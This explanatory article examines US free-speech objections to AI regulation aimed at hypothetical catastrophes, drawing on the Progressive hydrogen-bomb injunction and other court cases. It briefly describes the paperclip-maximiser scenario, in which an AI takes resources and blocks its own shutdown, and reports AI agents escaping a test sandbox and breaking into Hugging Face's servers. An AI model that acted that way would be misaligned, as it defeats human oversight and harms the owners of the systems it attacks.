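# Free speech objections to regulating AI models over hypothetical risks

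## The objection and the questions a court asks

Free speech objections to regulating artificial intelligence (AI) are legal arguments against laws that limit how companies and researchers build, release or write about AI models. In the United States, these arguments rest on the First Amendment, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech" and which courts also apply to state governments. The dispute is sharpest when a law aims to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a system escaping human control. Supporters of these laws want governments to act early because a response after the event may come too late. Opponents answer that a government needs proof of harm, not just fear of it, before it restricts expression.

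An AI model learns from data through training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's answers. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them, along with suitable software and hardware, can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Outputs are the text, images, code or actions that a model produces. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and laws often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. A hypothetical risk is a harm that has not occurred but that someone infers from reasoning, forecasts or tests. The term is neutral, since engineers and drug regulators deal with hypothetical risks every day, though mostly in fields where nobody claims that the product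 is speech.

### The argument in four steps

Reduced to its premises, the objection runs as follows:

1. Making or releasing an AI model is expression, or it serves the expression of other people.
2. A government may restrict expression only if it proves that the restriction prevents a real harm.
3. Thought experiments and forecasts do not prove a real harm.
4. Therefore a law that restricts making or releasing models because of thought experiments and forecasts is invalid.

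American courts demand proof of harm only for some restrictions on some kinds of expression, so an objector has to show that a model's link to speech is close enough to trigger a demanding test. Even then, the objection applies only to laws supported by nothing more than thought experiments and forecasts. It doesn't cover a law that the legislature can justify with test results or an actual accident.

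Kogan (2025) makes the scholarly argument closest to these steps in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*, published that March in a University of Pennsylvania law journal. He starts from a May 2023 public statement in which hundreds of signatories warned of human extinction from AI. He argues that the law protects the outputs of sophisticated AI systems as speech in many important cases, and infers that regulators' growing concern with extinction is "minimally actionable", meaning that they can lawfully do little about it. He also makes a factual claim, that such systems are unlikely to pose enough risk to justify overriding the Constitution. He welcomes the result because, in his view, a First Amendment that blocks needless rules against speculative risks helps the country benefit from new technology.

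The legal and factual claims could be wrong for different reasons. The legal claim concerns a model's outputs, but a law against catastrophe would more likely govern how a company trains a model or whether it may release one. Extending protection from the outputs to the model requires a further principle, that restricting a tool of expression amounts to restricting the expression. The factual claim is a judgement about probability, which new evidence can overturn. Kogan qualifies both claims somewhat ("many important cases", "minimally").

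### Who else makes it, and in what form

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil-liberties group, defends the missing principle about tools most plainly. Its president, Greg Lukianoff, told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that AI regulation puts speech and the creation of knowledge at risk, according to FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech* (2024). Later that year, FIRE's executive vice president, Nico Perrino, published an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (2024). He argues that the law should treat the tools of knowledge production as inseparable from the knowledge, and that government can no more regulate the printing press than the words on the page.

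The objection is partly right about American law. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so a state cannot restrict speech indirectly by burdening the press. But printing plants still have to obey fire codes and minimum wage laws. The law distinguishes rules that single out expression from rules that apply generally, and a rule on AI models could be either kind.

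FIRE's fuller position concerns more immediate harms and does not address catastrophe. FIRE (2025) maintains that existing laws on fraud, forgery, discrimination and defamation already cover most of what legislators fear from AI, and that liability belongs with the person who breaks the law, not the tool. It opposes compulsory watermarks and disclaimers. It also criticised a then-pending Texas bill that would have made developers publish regular risk reports and, in FIRE's view, would have pushed them to handicap their models to avoid offence. Relying on existing law is much less convincing for catastrophes than for defamation, because laws such as fraud statutes work by punishing someone afterwards. After a very large disaster there may be nobody left to compensate, and if an AI system acted without instructions, it may be hard to say who the wrongdoer was.

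*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues against waiting for a disaster before legislating. Mark and Scher both work at organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, and they favour restrictions. They observe that governments usually legislate after a disaster: the United States created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and Congress passed its main banking reform after unemployment had peaked in the Great Recession. A "misaligned" AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might leave no chance to try again. A court could accept all of this policy argument and still find that a given law abridges speech.

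In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, extends the objection from a model's outputs to its development. He relies partly on the right to receive information, which lets people encounter ideas whatever their source. He also relies on editorial control, a publisher's freedom to choose what it carries, which he finds in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media companies. He argues that a firm makes similar expressive choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and shapes its guardrails. This argument would give an objector grounds to challenge a law that dictates how a model must behave, but it seems less useful against a law that only requires a company to guard its weights from thieves. *Moody* also supports another reading. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional,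 found that almost every Justice had expressed doubt in that case about whether the use of AI tools counts as protected speech. The essay also doubts that the First Amendment will thwart heavy AI regulation in practice.

The economist Bryan Caplan makes the boldest version of the objection in a short blog post, *LLMs and SCOTUS*. He writes that the Supreme Court has let government regulate the economy almost without limit since the New Deal, so anything called an industry has little hope of escaping regulation. But large language models (LLMs) mainly produce words, and he argues that if their output is speech, almost all regulation of AI is illegal. He adds that even a convinced pessimist has to admit that existing models pose no "imminent" danger. Caplan nevertheless bets that the Court will side with the government.

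The objection relies too heavily on the word "imminent", which comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under that ruling, a state may punish the advocacy of lawbreaking only where a speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The rule covers incitement, not every law that affects speech. Commenters on the post argued that rules about training data or safety testing regulate conduct, and that an AI agent carrying out tasks looks more like a human agent than a text. Caplan also claims the support of three legal scholars whose position is narrower than his. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects outputs, chiefly because of the rights of the people who use the programs. Even if outputs are protected, a state might still be able to regulate training or release.

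### What a fear can rest on

Fear of a harm can rest on a thought experiment, an expert forecast, a laboratory test or an incident. Saying that thought experiments and forecasts prove nothing overlooks how much these kinds of evidence differ.

The standard thought experiment is the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003. Suppose someone gives an extremely capable AI the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI has no malice towards people, but they and their cities consist of atoms that could become paperclips or paperclip factories. It also can't make more paperclips if someone switches it off. It therefore has reason to take control of resources and prevent anyone from stopping it, and it eventually converts the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclips and factories. Bostrom's later work developed the two ideas behind the story,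 that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, however trivial, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and stay in operation.

The paperclip maximiser story shows how a harmless instruction might lead to disaster, but it offers a court very little evidence because it isn't about an actual model and gives no date or probability. The objection is strongest against a ban based on this story alone. Such a ban would restrict a model because a disaster is conceivable, and a disaster could conceivably follow from nearly any chemistry book.

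Expert forecasts add the judgement of people who know the technology. Kogan begins with one, a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including top executives from three leading AI companies. The warning carries some weight because many of the signatories were building the technology, and people seldom disparage their own product, though a sceptic could reply that big firms can gain from rules that keep out small ones. But the statement contains no probability and no explanation of how the harm would happen, so a judge could not test it. A forecast with numbers, stated assumptions and a record of past accuracy would be much better evidence.

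In a laboratory test, testers give a particular model a dangerous task under controlled conditions, such as breaking into a computer network built for the test, and count how often it succeeds. Other people can repeat the test, and the developer can dispute the result, which is roughly what courts want from evidence. The test is weaker evidence of harm outside the laboratory. A model that succeeds with its safeguards off may fail with them on, and a model that can explain a dangerous procedure does harm only if someone is able and willing to carry it out.

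The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, co-hosted a meeting on 24 August 2026 about a series of recent AI incidents (harms or near misses). According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced serious containment failures in the preceding weeks. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in of this kind is no longer hypothetical. Extinction still is, and a government that cites the break-in as a reason to fear it has to argue from a small harm to an enormous one. Still, the events bear on Kogan's factual claim, which he published more than a year before them. They are also hard to reconcile with the premise that a model is expression, because breaking into someone else's servers is not speech,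 whether a person or an AI does it.

In any dispute, then, it matters a great deal which of these grounds the government relied on.

### What a government can regulate

It matters just as much what the law restricts. "Regulating AI" can mean any of the following:

- Training. A law might require a licence before a company begins a training run above a certain size. Barthold's point about editorial control applies to the choice of data and objectives, less obviously to the quantity of computation.
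- Weights. A law might forbid a developer to publish them, or require approval first. Whether weights are speech at all is in dispute: Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A milder rule might cover access through an API, the channel by which customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers.
- Outputs. A law might forbid a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, or make its developer pay for harm that its answers cause. Scholars disagree over whether these outputs are anybody's speech.
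- Research papers. A government might classify findings about how to build more capable systems, as it classifies some nuclear research. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment protects academic research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less fully.
- Disclosures. A law might make developers publish safety plans, report accidents or label what their models produce.

The objection is much stronger for some items on this list than for others. A research paper is clearly speech, so nearly all of First Amendment doctrine weighs against a state that wants to suppress one. A file of weights is mostly an instrument, like a compiled program, so an objector must first establish that it counts as speech. Mark and Scher therefore expect a scheme for licensing models to survive in court more easily than one for classifying papers. That may help a legislature, since models are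 more dangerous than papers for many of the feared harms.

### Does free speech law cover the activity?

A court hearing such a case asks whether free speech law covers the activity, which test applies, and whether the government has proved the harm that the test requires.

Coverage is the question of whether free speech law applies at all, which comes before the question of whether a restriction is justified. Many acts that consist of words are not covered. Two suppliers who fix prices do so by talking, but nobody thinks the law against price-fixing needs a First Amendment defence. With AI, it is hard to identify the speaker. Salib (2024) argues that when a model answers a question, no one with First Amendment rights communicates anything, because the model has no rights and neither its maker nor its user has thought of or endorsed what it produces. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson find the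 rights of the model's makers and users sufficient for coverage. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, also looks to human speakers and listeners.

Even where the First Amendment applies, it does not protect some categories of speech. *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity. These exceptions apply whether a person or a program composed the words. None of them obviously covers a model that might one day be dangerous.

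### Which test applies?

If the activity is covered, the court asks how the law defines what it restricts. The restriction can depend on viewpoint (no criticism of the governor), on content (no discussion of elections) or on neither (no loudspeakers after ten at night). Courts apply a stricter test the more a law depends on what people say.

Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that restrict speech based on its viewpoint or content. The government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, allowed larger signs for political messages than for directions to a church service. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) without finding that the town was hostile to churches.

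Intermediate scrutiny applies to many laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message. Such a law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court upheld a New York City rule that required bands in Central Park to use the city's sound technician to keep the noise down.

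Rational basis review, the most lenient test, applies to ordinary economic regulation. It requires only that a law have a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court applied this test to uphold an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription, though it acknowledged that the law might be wasteful.

Some AI laws are hard to place in these categories. A ban on models that explain how to culture a pathogen depends on subject matter, and so invites strict scrutiny. A rule that every developer above a certain size must protect its weights from theft doesn't mention subject matter. A rule against releasing any model that fails a biological weapons test falls in between. Its defenders would describe it as a rule about a dangerous capability, its opponents as a rule about what a model can tell people, and both descriptions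 are plausible. Salib concedes that if outputs were protected speech, even the best safety laws would have trouble passing the tests, which explains why he works so hard to show that the First Amendment doesn't cover outputs in the first place.

Courts apply special rules to prior restraints, which stop expression before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, as when a judge forbids a newspaper to print a story. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint from an administrative one. Courts presume that a classic restraint is unconstitutional, and the government can overcome that presumption only by showing a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Mark and Scher put government classification of AI research in this category. An administrative restraint is a licensing scheme, and it can stand if it has proper procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), for example,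 the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide quickly, go promptly to a judge and carry the burden of proof. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold the licensing of AI models on similar terms. They may be too confident, because Maryland's censors could look for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and no court has recognised a similar category of dangerous models.

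Compelled speech is a legal duty to say or publish something. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag and recite a pledge. Courts are much more tolerant of duties to state plain facts in commerce, such as the ingredients of a food. A developer's duty to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk resembles both, since it calls for facts and an opinion on a contested subject.

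### Has the government proved the harm?

The proof a government needs to defend a law depends almost entirely on which test the court applies. Under rational basis review, a legislature may act on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence", as the Supreme Court put it in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), so even a thought experiment might be enough. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". Strict scrutiny requires still more. An expert forecast could therefore be enough to uphold a law that a court treats as economic regulation, but useless in defending one that it treats as a restriction on speech. Whether forecasts prove anything thus depends on the test, and much of the dispute about evidence is a dispute about whether the First Amendment covers what the law regulates.

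Neither side can be quite comfortable with how the courts have treated remote but terrible dangers. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951) the leading opinion weighed the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, against the loss of speech. As a formula, a restriction is justified if

*p* × *H* > *B*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its gravity and *B* the cost to free expression. Put extinction into it and the answer is nearly always yes: a chance of one in a thousand that eight billion people die comes to eight million expected deaths, more than almost any loss of speech could outweigh. The paperclip maximiser would be enough, provided that someone could defend a probability slightly above zero. Free speech lawyers have good reason to distrust the formula, because the Court used it to uphold prison sentences for leaders of the American Communist Party who had taught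 and advocated revolution. *Brandenburg* replaced it, for advocacy, with the requirement of imminence. Carried over to AI, that requirement would err the other way, since a danger that grows with each generation of models might become imminent only when nobody could still prevent it.

Judges may also have to rule before hearing all the evidence. Challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that can suspend a law until the case is decided, and the judge has to estimate who will probably win. Perrino recounts how a judge blocked a California law on deceptive election content two weeks after it took effect. A state that gathers test results and incident reports before it legislates can present them at the injunction hearing, rather than relying on experts to explain the danger at trial, when its law may already have been suspended.

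## The hydrogen bomb article: United States v. Progressive (1979)

In 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop The Progressive, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, from publishing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The case is the closest American precedent for suppressing technical knowledge because of a predicted catastrophe. Nobody disputed that the article was speech, so the argument was mostly about proof. The hypothetical risk, inferred from expert opinion, was that the article might help more countries build the bomb and that one of them might use it.

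### The article and the secrecy law

Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" on assignment for The Progressive. He had no security clearance and worked from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The Harvard Crimson editorial *At Last* listed public libraries, scientific journals and the Encyclopedia Americana among the sources of the same information. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy did little for the country's safety and kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

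In late February the managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department answered that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

The suit relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act's category of "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The Act forbids anyone to disclose such data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the government seek an injunction. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, a column in the New York Law Journal, noted that this was unusual because the government did not have to show that anyone had ever classified the information or leaked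 it. In theory, the Act could restrict information that a physicist had worked out alone.

### What the experts disagreed about

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin decided the matter on written statements from experts and officials. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, stated for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the article, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's programmes knew them. The Secretaries of State and Defense added that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. Scientists on the other side thought the secret was small and poorly kept. In an affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they noted that the basic idea took up eleven lines of the manuscript.

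After the injunction, Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the government's Livermore laboratory, began a correspondence with Bethe that Warren did not see. Morland (2002) published it as *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder pointed out that a Soviet physicist had openly described the key principle in 1976, after which officials in Washington telephoned American laboratories and urged them to keep quiet about it. A year later, Livermore's classification officer reported that German scientists understood it too. Kidder also thought that Morland's diagram would mislead a bomb designer more than it would help one.

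Bethe was not persuaded. He replied that a foreigner would have to be very astute to put the scattered articles together, and that the most creative scientists don't usually read very much. He said France had taken ten years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, despite having excellent physicists. He worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not find the main idea without help. Kidder came to believe that Bethe conceded the point in his last letter, a cryptic handwritten note. That is Kidder's interpretation, however, and Morland, who published it, was a defendant in the case.

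As Kidder observed in May, the two men agreed about what each published article contained. They disagreed about whether anybody would collect the articles and draw the right conclusion. Expertise in physics gave neither man much advantage in predicting this, because it depended on human behaviour.

### Why Warren granted the injunction

Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a team of gifted scientists. But he worried that it might help a medium-sized nation build one faster by avoiding dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists working on the chain reaction in the late 1930s, who overlooked the fact that neutrons from one fission can cause further fissions. No nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

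He then compared the consequences of a mistaken ruling either way, and called the difference between them the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly blocked publication, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct.

Warren was visibly reluctant to issue an injunction. He proposed that a panel of five mediators try to settle the dispute, but the magazine's lawyer told him the editors would not bargain over their First Amendment rights, as The Press reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). On 26 March, Warren issued a preliminary injunction that was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

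Warren compared a likely result of one mistake with the worst conceivable result of the other. For the article to lead to annihilation, a foreign government would have to want a hydrogen bomb, build or already possess an atomic bomb to set it off, acquire the industry to make it, succeed sooner because of Morland, and then use the weapon or provoke someone else into using one. Warren put no probability on any of these steps. He asked whether the choice between life and a free press was really so stark, and answered that only time could tell.

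### Near and the Pentagon Papers

Warren needed an exception to the rule against prior restraints, and he found it in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota had allowed judges to shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and a prosecutor used the law against a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down but added that in wartime a government might still prevent someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops. Warren reasoned that machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers and that a nuclear war could start without warning, so technical details of a hydrogen bomb were now comparable to troop movements. The comparison is loose, because an enemy who learns when a ship sails can sink it that week, while a country that read Morland's article in 1979 would still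 have needed years to build a bomb.

The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government. A joint opinion of a few paragraphs found that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint, and each Justice also wrote separately. The famous standard comes from Justice Stewart's opinion, which one other Justice joined. He voted against the restraint because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher quote this as the ruling of the whole Court, which makes it look more settled than it is. Justice Brennan rejected any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture", though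 he left open suppressing information that would set in motion a nuclear holocaust.

Warren thought his case differed from the Pentagon Papers case in three ways. The Vietnam study was history, some of it twenty years old. The government had given no convincing reason why publishing it would do more than embarrass the country. Most important, in Warren's view, a statute covered the information in his case and authorised the injunction. A statute can't authorise what the First Amendment forbids, but it does show that the legislature, and not just the executive, has judged a kind of information dangerous.

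Warren's claim to have met Stewart's standard as well is much harder to accept. Stewart had required that the damage would "surely" result. In the body of the opinion, Warren wrote that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster. In his formal findings he wrote that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", but in his conclusions of law he wrote of a "likelihood" of such injury. It is also hard to see how damage can be immediate if it consists of a foreign weapons programme finishing earlier than it otherwise would.

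### How the case collapsed

The information kept appearing elsewhere, and in June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction after a researcher found a weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Warren heard the argument in secret on 12 June and refused. According to a Supreme Court opinion that Leagle (1979) reproduces, an appeals judge declined in part to bring the appeal hearing forward, and it remained set for 10 September, more than five months after the injunction.

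Charles Hansen, a computer programmer from California, then wrote a long letter about the design of the bomb. The Press Connection, a Madison newspaper, printed it in mid-September, and the government gave up trying to block the article. Its lawyers seemed by then to be worried about the lawsuit itself, since they told the court that some of their secret filings were more sensitive than the article, according to the newspaper report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case without an opinion. The article was published in November 1979, according to Parker (2009) in *United States v. Progressive Inc.* Morland recalls that it ran unaltered and six months late. In the same issue, The Progressive's editors admitted that the article contained technical errors and argued that the attempt to suppress it had disclosed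 more than the article did.

No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so it is not binding precedent. The government has been reluctant to seek another such injunction. In 2015 the Department of Energy objected to passages in a physicist's memoir of the hydrogen bomb project but did not try to block the book, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015).

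India claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea did in 2017. There seems to be no public evidence that Morland's article helped either country. This is only weak evidence against Warren's forecast, because even if the article had carried a 1% chance of disaster, the disaster probably would not have happened.

### The gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability

Warren's "disparity of risk" resembles the formula from *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Communist Party case, but leaves out the probability. Chief Justice Vinson, who wrote the leading opinion, took the formula from Learned Hand, an appeals judge in the same case. Vinson added that a government doesn't have to wait until revolutionaries are about to strike.

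Hand had already used nearly the same formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He reasoned that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The formula is workable for barges because they break loose fairly often and the accidents are recorded. Nobody had a comparable record for estimating the probability of a communist revolution in America, or of a magazine article leading to nuclear war.

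To see how much this matters, suppose that publishing a weapon design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 10 million deaths. The expected harm is

0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 deaths.

Suppose also that a judge would tolerate up to 1,000 expected deaths to keep the press free of censors. Naming such a limit is odd, but the formula requires one. The case is then exactly balanced. Now suppose the experts admit that the probability could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The expected harm then ranges from 100 deaths to 100,000, so the judge should clearly allow publication at the low end and clearly forbid it at the high end. The decision depends on which probability the judge chooses, and the formula doesn't help with that choice.

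Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. If the judge gives equal weight to 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the average is 33,700 expected deaths, nearly all of it from the highest estimate. The side whose witness gives the highest estimate therefore wins, unless the judge can dismiss that witness entirely.

The relevant probability is also smaller than it first appears, because an injunction removes only the risk that publication adds. If a disaster would kill 10 million people, and its chance is 1 in 10,000 with the article and 1 in 12,500 without it, the injunction prevents 200 expected deaths, not 1,000. Kidder's evidence about German and Soviet scientists was relevant to this difference. If the secret was already out, the injunction achieved very little, even though the bomb was just as terrible.

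The Supreme Court came close to admitting the difficulty in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). A judge had barred the press from reporting a murder suspect's confession before the trial. The Court applied Hand's formula and struck down the order, partly because the judge's prediction about the effect on jurors rested on factors "unknown and unknowable".

### When imminence comes too late

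The imminence test came from the prosecution of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who invited a television crew to film a rally where he spoke of possible "revengeance" against politicians and judges. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction but never formally overruled *Dennis*. The Court applied the new test strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), finding that a protester's shout that the crowd would take the street "later" was too indefinite to be imminent.

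The test suits advocacy because there is usually time to reply. Justice Brandeis explained in *Whitney v. California* (1927) that if discussion can still expose a falsehood, the remedy is more speech. Someone who hears a call for revolution can hear the arguments against it before acting. But more speech cannot refute a correct bomb design. If a court waits until a foreign government is about to test its weapon, an order against the magazine is useless.

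Even after a secret is published, it may still be possible to prevent the harm. Kidder thought that the only real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons was the supply of fissile material, and governments can control that supply long after the article is published. An imminence test therefore comes too late mainly when secrecy is the last obstacle to the harm, or when later obstacles are unreliable. A court would have to examine those obstacles in detail, which Warren hardly did.

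### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher take the Atomic Energy Act as a model for AI. They consider a scheme in which federal agencies could classify research findings that might lead to dangerous systems, even if a company or university made the discovery. Secrecy has worked temporarily before. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had in sufficient quantity. But the physicists in the United States had agreed among themselves to withhold the result, without a court order.

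A compulsory scheme would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher note that classifying research restrains nobody until the government enforces the classification, for example by asking a judge to block publication. The government would then have to meet Stewart's standard, which they think it could do only with hard evidence. They find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones, and consider *Progressive* weak support because the government dropped the case. They also conclude that no agency currently has the power to classify AI research, so Congress would first have to pass the kind of statute Warren relied on.

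This seems right, and if anything generous to the government. Parts of the comparison with the bomb hold. A published training method is as hard to recall as a published weapon design, and a good research paper helps a laboratory that has fallen behind avoid blind alleys, much as Warren feared the bomb article would help its readers.

But nobody in Warren's court doubted that hydrogen bombs work. The United States had exploded its first in 1952, so the experts had to argue only about whether the article would help anyone build one sooner. A government that wanted to suppress an AI paper would have to prove both that the paper would speed up development and that the resulting system would be dangerous. Researchers dispute the mechanism by which a misaligned AI would cause extinction, and no experiment is equivalent to a test explosion. The two uncertainties multiply, so if each probability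 could be wrong by a factor of 100, the expected harm could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no demonstration of AI destruction. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July weakens that claim somewhat, though it was far from a demonstration on the scale of a hydrogen bomb test.

The secrecy rule would also be difficult to write. "Design of atomic weapons" is a fairly narrow subject, but a better way to train a model is useful for translation and drug discovery as well as for anything dangerous. Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details of a bomb to debate nuclear policy. That would be harder to say about AI, because outside researchers need technical results to find flaws in the models. The rule would also be harder to enforce. Mark and Scher concede that AI development faces much lower physical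 barriers than a nuclear weapons programme. Those lower barriers make early secrecy more valuable, because fewer later obstacles remain, but also less likely to last.

The analogy is better for misuse by people. A paper with tested instructions for using a model to make a known pathogen would resemble Morland's article quite closely, because the pathogen would already be known to kill. The government could show a judge how often testers had succeeded with the instructions. Against a paper about training more capable models, it would have to rely largely on forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists told Warren in 1979 that genetic engineering might one day produce a conflict like the one over Morland's article, as it did with the bird flu papers of 2011.

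## Violent video games, TikTok and deepfakes: how courts test predicted harm

Judge Warren had less than three weeks to predict, from affidavits, the consequences of publishing a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. The Supreme Court has since considered more carefully how much proof a government needs when it burdens speech to prevent a future harm. Its main cases involve much smaller dangers, but in each of them a government acted on a prediction, and several of those governments won.

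### Cable television

In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. A system with more than 12 channels and more than 300 subscribers had to set aside up to a third of its channels for local commercial stations that asked to be carried. The risk was hypothetical, based on an economic forecast. Over 60% of households with a television subscribed to cable, and cable companies competed with broadcasters for advertising, so Congress reasoned that a cable company could gain by dropping a local station. Congress predicted that a dropped station would lose viewers, then revenue, and might eventually close, which would leave the 40% of Americans without cable with less free television.

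Cable companies and programmers sued. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny because the rule applied regardless of what a station broadcast, but it did not uphold the law. Justice Kennedy, writing for four Justices on this point, said the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will relieve them in a direct and material way. Although Congress had held three years of hearings, he could not tell from the evidence whether local broadcasting was in genuine danger, so the Court sent the case back to the lower court.

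After another 18 months of fact-finding, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by a single vote in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997). The Court said judges must defer to what Congress finds about both the harm and the remedy if Congress has substantial evidence, because otherwise judges would take over the legislature's traditional job of making predictions. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought the majority had misapplied intermediate scrutiny. She accepted that Congress deserves some deference, but thought courts must still examine for themselves the interests it asserts.

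A harm can therefore be "real" before it happens. Congress can act on a forecast if it draws reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. The cable forecast was easier to support because it was about an existing industry. Lawmakers could count cable subscribers and find out who owned which channels, and more evidence was available when the first record was too thin.

### California's violent video games

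California relied on the *Turner* rulings to defend a 2005 law that banned selling or renting violent video games to minors. The law covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, if the game was also patently offensive and had no serious value for minors. A shop that broke the law faced a fine of up to $1,000. The games industry sued before the state could enforce the law.

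In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's law on violent video games by seven votes to two. Justice Scalia, writing for five Justices, found that games communicate ideas just as books and films do, so a law that singled out violent ones restricted speech because of its content. He refused to treat violent material for children as a new category of unprotected speech, writing that a legislature can't create such a category by weighing the value of some speech against its harm to society. California therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which meant identifying an "actual problem" and showing that restricting speech was necessary to solve it.

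The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that under *Turner* it didn't have to, because a legislature may predict such a link from competing studies. Scalia replied that *Turner* applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. Under strict scrutiny, the state bears the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

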